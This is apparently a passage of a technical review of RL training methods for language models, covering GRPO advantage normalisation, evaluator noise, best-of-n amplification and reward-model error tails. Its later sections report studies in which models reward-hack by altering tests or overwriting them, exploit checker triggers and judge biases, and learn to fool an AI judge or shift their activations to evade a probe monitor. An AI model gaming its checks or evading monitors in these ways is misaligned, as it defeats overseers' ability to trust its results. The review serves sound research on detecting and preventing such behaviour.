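Mean-centred advantages are small in a near-tie, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes them large again. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 become weights of −0.58 three times and 1.73. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 become the same weights. Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 10⁻⁶ makes little difference. Even if the fourth response led by 0.00001, its weight would be 81% of what it would be without the constant.

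The division preserves relative distances within a group. In the running example, the responses that scored 2.0 and 1.9 still get similar weights because the other two are much worse. With only two responses, there are no relative distances to preserve, so the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1 whatever the gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, apart from the KL penalty, GRPO with groups of two thus maximises a win rate against the previous policy. With very large groups, it maximises the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that prompt. Changing the group size therefore changes how much of the margin the method uses.

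### Illusory advantages in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute a failure in image generators to this division. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with GRPO and several reward models. The reward models gave very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and GRPO turned the small gaps between scores into large weights. Wang and colleagues call the result an *illusory advantage*.

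When UnifiedReward was the reward model, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, the images became badly over-saturated from about step 160. Training on HPSv2's scores also lowered the model's score on a test of how well images follow their prompts, from 61.3 to 58.8. HPSv2's scores had the smaller spread within each group, which fits the explanation.

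To fix this, Wang and colleagues compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. With a model built for such comparisons, the test score rose to 69.5, against 63.6 for GRPO on UnifiedReward's scores. They also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, which separates the effect of the new reward from that of the new judge. This greatly reduced the dark style but raised the test score only to 64.3, so most of the improvement on the test came from the better judge. The method also tolerated some noise, with the score falling only to 67.9 when the researchers reversed a random 10% of comparisons.

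The remedy works less well as a test of the explanation, because GRPO normalises the win rates too. In a group of eight with no ties and a consistent ranking, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the weights run from −1.53 to 1.53. Nearly identical images therefore still produce a full-strength update. Win rates do limit outliers, which could otherwise get a weight of up to 2.65, and this may be why they helped. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the win rates within a group always have the same total. Their average therefore can't rise as the policy improves, and a developer needs a separate measure of progress.

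### Collapse when every attempt fails

Two 2026 studies tested the division more directly by removing it. Both examined groups in which every attempt fails, so the task reward is tied and a small extra reward determines the weights.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also earned a small reward for improving its prediction of what it would observe next, multiplied by a coefficient λ of 0.1. If every attempt fails and this extra reward accounts for most of the spread, the normalised weight of attempt i is approximately

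λ(sᵢ − s̄)/(λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ,

where sᵢ is the attempt's total prediction reward before scaling, and s̄ and σₛ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The coefficient cancels, so making the extra reward smaller doesn't make it safer. When Wang cut λ from 0.1 to 0.01, the largest weights stayed at about ±7 and the agent still failed. Weights this large were possible because the software normalised over all the steps of all four attempts, up to about 200 samples.

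The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict. Their prediction accuracy approached 100%, and their success rate fell to almost zero. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room. Removing the division after the collapse did not help the agent recover, although removing it from the start prevented the collapse.

Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random values of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The success rate was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any extra reward. In this run, amplified random tie-breaking did serious damage, but much less than a tie-breaker that the policy could learn to satisfy.

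Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar failure with a length penalty. Qwen2.5 models earned 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus up to 0.3 for length. When all five responses to a problem were wrong, the shortest got the highest score. In a typical all-wrong group, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.09, and normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation, turned them into weights of about ±1.4, which Yu calls *phantom advantages*. Without the division, the weights would have been about ±0.12, roughly a sixth of those in a group with both right and wrong answers.

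These are the final success rates in the two studies:

| Task and model | Comparison | With division | Mean-centring only | With division, all-fail groups dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 49.5% without the extra reward | 1.0% | 51.6% | 39.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.5% before training | 8.0% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B | 52% before training | 0.0% | 67.5% | 64.7% |

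On GSM8K, the policy ended up writing responses of 3 to 18 tokens. Many of the results come from single runs, and Yu's lasted only 40 steps, but the differences are far larger than the usual variation between runs. The same change also prevented the collapse on three tasks, with models from two generations.

Some consistent tie-breakers do less damage. When Yu reversed the length preference, so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy after 40 steps was 73.6%. A padded response can still include the answer, whereas a one-token response has no room for the working. However, accuracy alone would not show a gradual drift towards padding.

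Winner-only training has the same weakness if it selects by the combined score. In one of Yu's all-wrong groups, it would train the model on the shortest wrong answer with a weight of 1, no matter how small the length penalty is. It avoids this only if it also requires the winner to be correct.

### Slow learning when rewards barely vary

Removing the division also has a drawback, because a small spread in rewards can reflect real differences in quality. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that plain policy gradients learn slowly when the rewards for likely responses vary little. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards on a prompt. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds even if the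 reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with leave-one-out REINFORCE, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the teachers ranked all pairs correctly but had deliberately compressed scores, with a variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had score variances between 0.31 and 0.63. All the teachers used the same overall scale.

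The perfect ranker raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate teachers did. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation came partly from including a perfect ranker with compressed scores, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general. Variance and accuracy together predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect teachers and could fall.

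Compressing the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Dividing by the standard deviation would also undo the compression, so this operation, which caused the collapses above, is useful when small score differences reflect real differences in quality.

The strength of the update should depend on how the spread of the scores compares with the evaluator's error. A spread of 0.01 justifies a strong update if the scores are accurate to 0.001, but almost none if their noise is 0.5. The standard deviation of the scores is the same in both cases. One way to account for the difference would be to add the evaluator's noise level to the standard deviation, in place of the usual 10⁻⁶. With a noise level of 0.1, scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 would get weights of −0.02 and 0.07, while scores of 0, 0, 0 and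 1 would get −0.47 and 1.41. Scoring the same responses several times would give an estimate of an AI judge's noise. A reward model that always repeats its scores would need a comparison with human judgments instead.

Tang, Xie and Lin's simpler option, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, would correct for scores that are compressed on every prompt.

### Minimum margins and dropped groups

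A developer can also skip any pair whose measured scores are too close. Suppose the minimum margin is 1.0 in the example at the start of this section, where each score has noise of 0.5:

| True difference | Pairs kept | Wrong winner among those kept | Wrong winner with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 37% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.5% | 8% |

The rule removes most near-ties but also discards half the clear pairs. It hardly improves the near-ties that remain, because noise pushed most of them over the threshold.

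Winner-only training can use a margin without discarding the prompt, by imitating every response that scores within that margin of the top score. In the running example, a margin of 0.2 would keep the responses that scored 2.0 and 1.9. If the scores of two equally good responses differ only by a length bonus of 0.1, and the evaluator adds no noise, training imitates both. If the bonus were larger than the margin, training would still imitate only the response that received it.

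Dropping tied groups works well when the ties are exact and the developer defines them by the right score. In Yu's GSM8K experiment, dropping groups in which every answer had the same correctness gave the 75.4% accuracy in the table. Dropping groups in which every *combined* score was the same left accuracy at 4.0%, because small differences in length left few groups tied. Yu confirmed this with the software for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces tied groups with new ones. Accuracy was 76.3% when filtering on correctness and 16.0% when filtering on the combined score. Filtering on correctness required extra groups in 29 of 40 steps, while filtering on the combined score never did.

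Checker errors make exact ties rarer. When Yu reversed 15% of the verdicts at random, the share of groups that passed the correctness filter rose from 22% to 69%. Accuracy was about the same in that single run. In Wang's experiment, the filter removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, which may be why the agent finished ten points below the baseline.

### Breaking ties with better information

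Tied groups can contain useful information if a judge can find it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained software agents whose attempts either passed or failed a set of tests. Their method compares the failed attempts with each other:

1. The policy acts as a judge and decides which of two failed attempts made more progress. It sees a correct fix for reference, which it did not have during the attempt.
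2. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score for each attempt.
3. The method standardises the scores and sets any score within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero. This range is the *dead zone*.
4. It turns the remaining scores into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can never score higher than a successful one.

Wu and colleagues tested versions of the method with Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

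| Extra reward for failed attempts | Average accuracy | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Random | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| From comparisons, no dead zone | 32.0% | 45.6% |
| From comparisons, dead zone | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| From comparisons, dead zone and smoothing | 33.2% | 46.6% |

The full method beat both a version with no extra reward and a version that broke ties at random. The evidence for the dead zone itself is weak. Adding it raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while accuracy typically varied by about a point between evaluation runs, and it lowered the success rate over three attempts.

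The dead zone also depends on the spread of the scores, because it is applied after they are standardised. Fitted scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01 would get the full bonus or penalty, just as scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 would. The dead zone removes middling attempts from a group, but it can't identify a group whose attempts are all about equally good. To identify such groups, a developer would have to apply it before standardising, in units that reflect the judge's reliability.

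### Preference models that allow ties

Annotators who must choose a winner between two equally good responses will label them almost at random. DPO can then keep widening the gap between their implicit rewards, because it has no finite target for that gap.

Some preference models add a tie as a third possible label. A standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the probabilities of a win for the first response, a tie and a win for the second proportional to

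exp(d/2), ν and exp(−d/2),

where d is the difference between their scores and ν controls how common ties are. With ν = 1, equally good responses tie a third of the time, and responses two points apart tie 24% of the time. A tie label pulls the two scores together and has no effect once they are equal, so it gives training a finite target of zero for the gap. The label helps only if annotators use it when they can't see a meaningful difference. If they still pick the longer response out of habit, the bias remains.

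Removing near-ties from the data is simpler, but it may discard more useful information than it appears to. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that two factors govern how efficiently the ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns: the margin between the responses in each pair (larger margins make learning easier) and how well the comparisons connect different responses. Dropping every close pair raises the average margin, but it could also remove the comparisons that link similar responses.

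### Choosing pairs by their place in the distribution

With many samples per prompt, a developer can avoid near-ties by choosing pairs whose scores are far apart. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs. For each of four starting models, the researchers trained a separate DPO model on each type of pair.

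Pairing a response at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%. The training loss barely fell when both responses came from the top of the distribution, which suggests that the model could not easily distinguish them. DPO also lowers the probability of the losing response, which in these pairs is itself well above average, so the low win rate may reflect more than unreliable labels.

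Pairing the best response with the worst, which gives the widest reward gap, produced the lowest training loss but a lower win rate than some pairs with a smaller gap. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also be so unusual that the policy learns little from avoiding it.

One recommendation for developers with fewer samples is to use the highest-scoring of all the responses as the winner and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the loser. The lowest of five is described as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), but if scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only 1.16σ below the mean. The method still works, which suggests that the loser's exact score isn't critical, as long as the response is clearly worse than the winner but not an extreme failure.

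These results fit Sun and colleagues' choice of smaller target margins for ambiguous pairs, but they are hard to reconcile with Rho's finding that extra weight on small-gap pairs helps. However, Rho reweighted pairs within a mixed dataset, while Xiao and colleagues trained on one type of pair at a time. A model may benefit from some close comparisons once it has learned the obvious ones. Choosing pairs by standard deviations also leaves near-tied prompts in the data. If a prompt's responses are so similar in quality that σ is 0.01, the pair at μ ± 2σ differs by only 0.04, and DPO initially gives it the same weight as a pair that differs by 4.

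## Systematic evaluator errors and repeated training rounds

A systematic error favours the same kind of response in every training round, so each round can add to the damage from the last, whereas random noise favours different responses each time. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and the evaluator scores these responses above all others. One of them will then be selected from every group that contains any. A group of four contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%, so a policy that perfectly imitates the selected responses will invent a citation in about 0.4% of its own.

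Sessa and colleagues point out that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ. After M rounds of best-of-4, the flawed share is therefore 1 − 0.999^(4ᴹ). Exponential weighting instead multiplies the odds of a flawed response by exp(lead/β) each round, where the lead is how much higher the evaluator scores flawed responses than the others. For simplicity, the others all get the same score here.

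| Share of flawed responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, any lead | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64% |
| Exponential, lead of 0.1β | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| Exponential, lead of 1.5β | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 28.8% | 64% |
| Exponential, lead of 3β | 2.0% | 28.8% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

Which method amplifies an evaluator's error more therefore depends on the size of the error. Best-of-4 makes a rare flaw about four times as common each round, even if the evaluator gives it only a tiny lead in reward. Exponential weighting amplifies the flaw less than best-of-4 does if that lead is below about 1.4β, and more if it is well above. GRPO is closer to best-of-4 here, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges small leads.

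Repeated best-of-n selection removes the effect of moderate evaluator errors, but keeps amplifying any error that places flawed responses at the very top of the ranking. If the evaluator overrates flawed responses only enough to place them at the 90th percentile, they are 2.9 times as common as at the start after one round of best-of-4 and 3.3 times as common after two. After three rounds, they fall to 8% of their original frequency because better responses now win nearly every group.

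### Where each round starts

In the table, each round starts from the policy produced by the previous round. If a KL penalty ties the policy to the original model throughout, exponential weighting multiplies the odds only once. With a lead of 3β, the flawed share stops at 2.0%, however long training lasts. With best-of-4, the share would stop at 0.4% if every group came from the original model.

Stopping there also gives up most of the benefit of training. In Sessa and colleagues' summarisation experiments, measured reward soon levelled off after one-off distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising with repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4. They warn that too large an n leads to *overoptimisation*, in which measured reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. A small n in each round doesn't prevent this, since five rounds of best-of-4 amount to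 best-of-1,024, whose distribution can lie up to 5.9 nats from the original model.

A developer can also limit the flawed share by mixing unselected responses from the original model into each round's training data. With best-of-4, more than three-quarters of the data must be original to keep the flawed share low. It settles near 0.4% if 80% of the data is original, but still climbs to about 46% if only half is.

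Training a new reward model on old winners doesn't help either. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs, each with a best-of-n winner and an independently drawn response. They prove that the model's score for a response approaches ln(πₙ/π₀) plus a constant, which preserves the ranking used to pick the winners. They assume this ranking is correct. If the ranking puts flawed responses first, the new reward model will too, and with n = 4 it will score them about 2.1 points above a median response even if the original scores barely differed.

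### Wrong responses among those that pass

For a pass/fail checker, the damage depends on how many right responses the policy produces. Let p be the share of responses that are right and a the false positive rate, and suppose the checker never rejects a right response. Then a share p of all responses are right and accepted, and (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted, so the wrong share of the accepted responses is

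(1 − p)a / [p + (1 − p)a].

If an evaluator accepts every right response and 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is 4.8% when half of all responses are right, 49% when 5% are right and 83% when 1% are right. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the problem worse, because it adds training examples from prompts on which the policy almost always fails.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, checked this on math problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the policy needed before the checker had accepted at least one response and rejected at least one. Human experts and two AI judges then re-examined accepted responses from each group:

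| Share of accepted responses judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Rao and colleagues attribute the problem to lucky guesses, solutions with a correct answer but broken reasoning. Their method, PACE, samples two responses to each problem rather than searching for rare successes. If one is right and the other wrong, they become a preference pair for DPO. If both are wrong, PACE gives the policy a failed attempt and the correct answer, and the policy writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from this solution and keeps the solution only if the policy can recover the answer from the remaining steps.

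In a further test, they changed 20% of the reference answers to a single wrong value that was easy to match. They compared PACE with ordinary DPO on best-of-n winners, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Samples where it found a match for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, n = 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| DPO, n = 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
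| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The larger group matched far more false answers, as the theory predicts, but the run with n = 2 ended with the lowest accuracy by more than six points. Rao and colleagues blame a shortage of training pairs, but that run lost only 12% of its pairs to false answers, so this can't be the whole explanation. The result may not carry over to winner-only training, because DPO also uses the losing response. A false reference answer can therefore make DPO raise the probability of a wrong solution and lower that of a right one in the same update.

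The evidence against large groups is also weaker than it appears from the human check. With correct labels, increasing n from 2 to 16 lowered the Llama model's final accuracy from 21.7% to 20.7% but raised Qwen3-4B's from 56.7% to 57.8%. When Rao and colleagues gave every Llama run the same 5,000 training pairs, ordinary DPO's accuracy varied by only 0.1 points between group sizes.

### Why best-of-n gets worse beyond some n

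Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse selection with a reward model whose scores are usually close to the true reward but occasionally far off. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the original policy's responses. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average true reward lost by best-of-n, compared with a good reference policy, is at most

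C/n + ε√n.

C measures how rarely the original policy produces the responses that the good policy prefers. As n grows, the first term falls because the group is more likely to contain a good response, and the second term rises because the group is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

The square root appears because selection can make a response up to n times as common. Suppose responses with invented citations make up 0.1% of the total and score 1 despite a true reward of 0, while every other score is exact. Then ε is √0.001, or about 0.03. The bound on the damage, ε√n, is 0.06 at n = 4 and about 1 at n = 1,024. At n = 1,024, flawed responses make up 64% of the selected responses.

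The best n balances the two terms. Even at that n, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 against 0.001. Huang and colleagues' *pessimistic* method reaches the lower figure with these weights:

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1. The method estimates λ from a sample, then accepts responses at random with probability proportional to their weight. This is the straight-line weight with a cut-off that Dai and Du derived by penalising the squared relative change in each response's probability. The penalty is useful here because the same squared change limits how much the policy can gain from the reward model's errors.

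For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as common, so the flawed share stays below about 1.1% however many responses the method draws. Exponential weights at the same β can differ by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues note that exponential weighting can miss the best possible rate for every choice of β. But their guarantee covers a single round from a fixed policy, and retraining on the selected responses would multiply the flawed share again.

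They compared the two methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 samples per problem and reward models of four sizes. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
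| 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n gave worse answers to school maths problems than no selection, and the pessimistic method prevented this. Most other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best β but kept n fixed at 8,192. They didn't train a model on the selected responses.

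### Errors without a practical upper limit

The usual protection against reward errors is a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original policy. If it instead raises the share of scores above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵, it gains at least 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so the true reward barely changes. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is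 e⁻ᵗ, producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

Winner-only training is also vulnerable to evaluator errors. Kwa and colleagues study a policy restricted to responses that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a very large n. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a true reward with a much lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to its starting level, because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

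Current reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, the safer kind. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.03. But light-tailed errors guarantee success only if they are independent of true quality, which they probably aren't in practice. Bounded scores can't have heavy tails, so pass/fail checkers avoid this failure, but not the systematic errors in the rest of this section.

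Some selection rules limit average harm regardless of how the evaluator scores responses. A *quantilizer*, which AI safety researchers have proposed as an alternative to choosing the best option, picks at random from the top share q of a policy's responses. This makes no response more than 1/q times as common. If harm is never negative and the original policy's average harm is h, the quantilizer's average harm is therefore at most h/q. The corresponding bound for best-of-n is nh, so best-of-4 has the same bound as choosing at random from the top quarter. But each round of training on best-of-4 multiplies the bound by 4, so after five rounds it is 1,024h, which gives little protection.

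### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted errors in a checker for decimal arithmetic and used it to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. With a correct checker, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. The planted errors had three kinds of effect.

False negatives only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost no answers passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic.

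False positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was accepting nearly everything within about 50 training steps, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing a certain phrase, the damage depended on the phrase. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with one phrase and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The first phrase was compatible with careful working, but the second belonged to a style of response in which the model invented the results of its calculations, so rewarding the phrase also taught the model to do this.

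Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the true advantage of the responses that contained a phrase before training. They then repeated the experiment with many phrases:

| Responses with the phrase | Phrase common at the start | Phrase rare at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Accuracy levels off early | The phrase spreads, and accuracy levels off early |
| Worse than average | Accuracy collapses | The phrase dies out, with little effect |

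We can't predict these outcomes from a checker's overall error rate. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted wrong answers to one side of the correct value, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the models ended up worse, probably because they now learned to guess consistently high or low.

The rare phrases disappeared while the invented citations grew from 0.1% to 64% because a pass/fail checker judged the phrases, and it can't score a flawed response above a correct one. If 20% of the responses to a prompt are correct and 0.1% are flawed but accepted, winner-only training increases both in the same proportion, and the flawed share ends at 0.5%. Common triggers can still become dominant, probably because one trigger works on every problem while each problem needs its own correct answer.

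Some systematic errors don't spread. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests accepted wrong programs. This inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems, and the accepted errors didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

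These experiments used magnitude-weighted training, so they don't show whether winner-only training would have found the same triggers faster.

### Filtering out reward hacks

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task. One defence is to filter hacks out of the training data, but filters miss some.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built number puzzles that a model can solve or cheat on by changing the test or the puzzle. They collected 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a standard winner-only filter. About 1.2% of the kept attempts had cheated. The researchers fine-tuned six models on this data and then trained them with GRPO, using the same flawed test. All six almost never cheated at the start of GRPO, but the cheating rate in two Qwen models peaked at 80–90%. Neither of those two had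 learned to cheat when trained with GRPO alone.

Winner-only training introduced the cheating, and magnitude-weighted training amplified it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating even after the same fine-tuning. In smaller models, a higher share of cheating in the data made cheating appear sooner in later training, even when dataset size was fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering on the true reward instead of the test result removed the inherited cheating. That was easy here because the arithmetic is simple to check, but developers usually rely on a flawed test because they have nothing better.

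A filter that catches only some kinds of hack may change which kind the policy learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments with a monitor that could detect only some hacks. Models kept hacking whether the researchers penalised detected hacks or dropped them from training, and they used the undetectable kinds almost exclusively. The paper's own method confines what the model learns from flagged responses to a removable set of added parameters. In one setting the trained model hacked on up to 38% of attempts, but deleting those parameters brought all kinds of hacking close to zero. Because this method never penalised detected hacks, it did not push the model towards undetectable ones.

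Even a filter that catches every hack doesn't train the policy against hacking. A dropped response has zero weight, but it can gain some of the probability that training takes away from wrong answers. Suppose 10% of responses are correct, 10% are hacks and 80% are wrong, and each kind has its own logit. If a developer drops the hacks and uses mean-centred weights for the rest, the hacks' share rises to 15% before it starts to fall.

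Penalising hacks trains the policy against them, but the policy may also learn to fool the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could pass by overwriting the tests, and penalised responses that a monitor flagged. One monitor was an AI judge and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still learned to hack. Against the judge, the model surrounded its hacks with more explanation, and against the probe it eventually shifted its own activations. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked as well or better, although their accuracy, 70% or 90%, was no higher than the real monitors'. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Because the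 errors were random, the model couldn't learn to raise the average reward for hacking.

Adding easier problems to the training set also reduced hacking. This fits the formula for false positives, since honest attempts receive reward more often when the policy can solve more of the problems.

### Checking, capping and auditing the winners

A second evaluator can slow the growth of a flaw, but how much depends on whether it makes the same mistakes every round. Suppose it rejects 75% of the invented citations among the best-of-4 winners and accepts everything else. If it misses a random quarter each round, the flawed share stays close to 0.1%, because rejection cancels the fourfold growth. If it always misses the same quarter, those responses start at 0.025% and grow fourfold each round. The flawed share then reaches 22.6% after five rounds, the level it would reach after four rounds without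 the second evaluator.

Adding more evaluators of the same kind is therefore a weak remedy. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining reward models reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors. Summing scores for different qualities can even cause hacking. Suppose a short response always earns a point for brevity, while a careful attempt is too long to earn that point but earns one for correctness 90% of the time. Training on the sum then favours short wrong answers. Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems within four attempts when Li and colleagues added a brevity reward to its correctness reward, and 58% when they gave credit for brevity only to correct answers.

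Evaluators also need updating as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI checker, working without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Another group found that retraining a judge on the tricks that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found tricks that worked 9–31% of the time. Occasionally using a correct checker also helps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step was enough when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off early, but preventing a collapse required using one every second step.

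Capping the score can limit the effect of an evaluator's flaw over any number of rounds. Suppose a developer caps each prompt's scores at the original policy's 90th percentile. The top 10% of responses, including the flawed 0.1%, then tie, and a fair tie-break gives flawed responses no advantage over the rest of that group. Repeated training moves the policy towards the top 10%, and the flawed share never exceeds 1%. This works for both best-of-n and exponential weighting, and the end result is a quantilizer with q = 10%. However, training can no longer favour the best responses within the top 10%. The cap also has to stay fixed, because recalculating it each round lets the flawed share grow again.

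Audits work best on winners, because selection makes the flaw more common among them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented citation, a reviewer would need to read about 3,000 ordinary responses or 750 best-of-4 winners. Five rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-1,024, so a developer can preview their effect before training by running best-of-1,024 on a few prompts. Reading three of those winners would give the same 95% chance. This requires generating about 3,000 responses, which is usually much cheaper than having people read them.

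The preview can reveal only flaws that the current policy already produces and the reviewer recognises. In Rao and colleagues' check, the AI judges found about a quarter to a half as many wrong solutions as the human experts did.
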